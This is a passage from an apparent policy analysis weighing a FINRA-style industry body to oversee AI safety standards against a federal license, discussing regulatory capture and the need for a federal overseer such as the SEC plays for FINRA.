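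A stronger version would be an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that licenses and disciplines US stockbrokers. Leading AI companies have proposed one to oversee safety standards, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them, according to King & Spalding. Such a body could pay engineers more than the government does and change its tests without waiting for a new regulation. It would also let the largest developers write rules for their smaller competitors, so critics who fear regulatory capture should prefer a federal license.

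The comparison with FINRA also understates the government's role. Federal law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from its decisions. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the Commission had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could block its members' releases would probably need a federal overseer too, and Congress would have to decide how much discretion that overseer should have.
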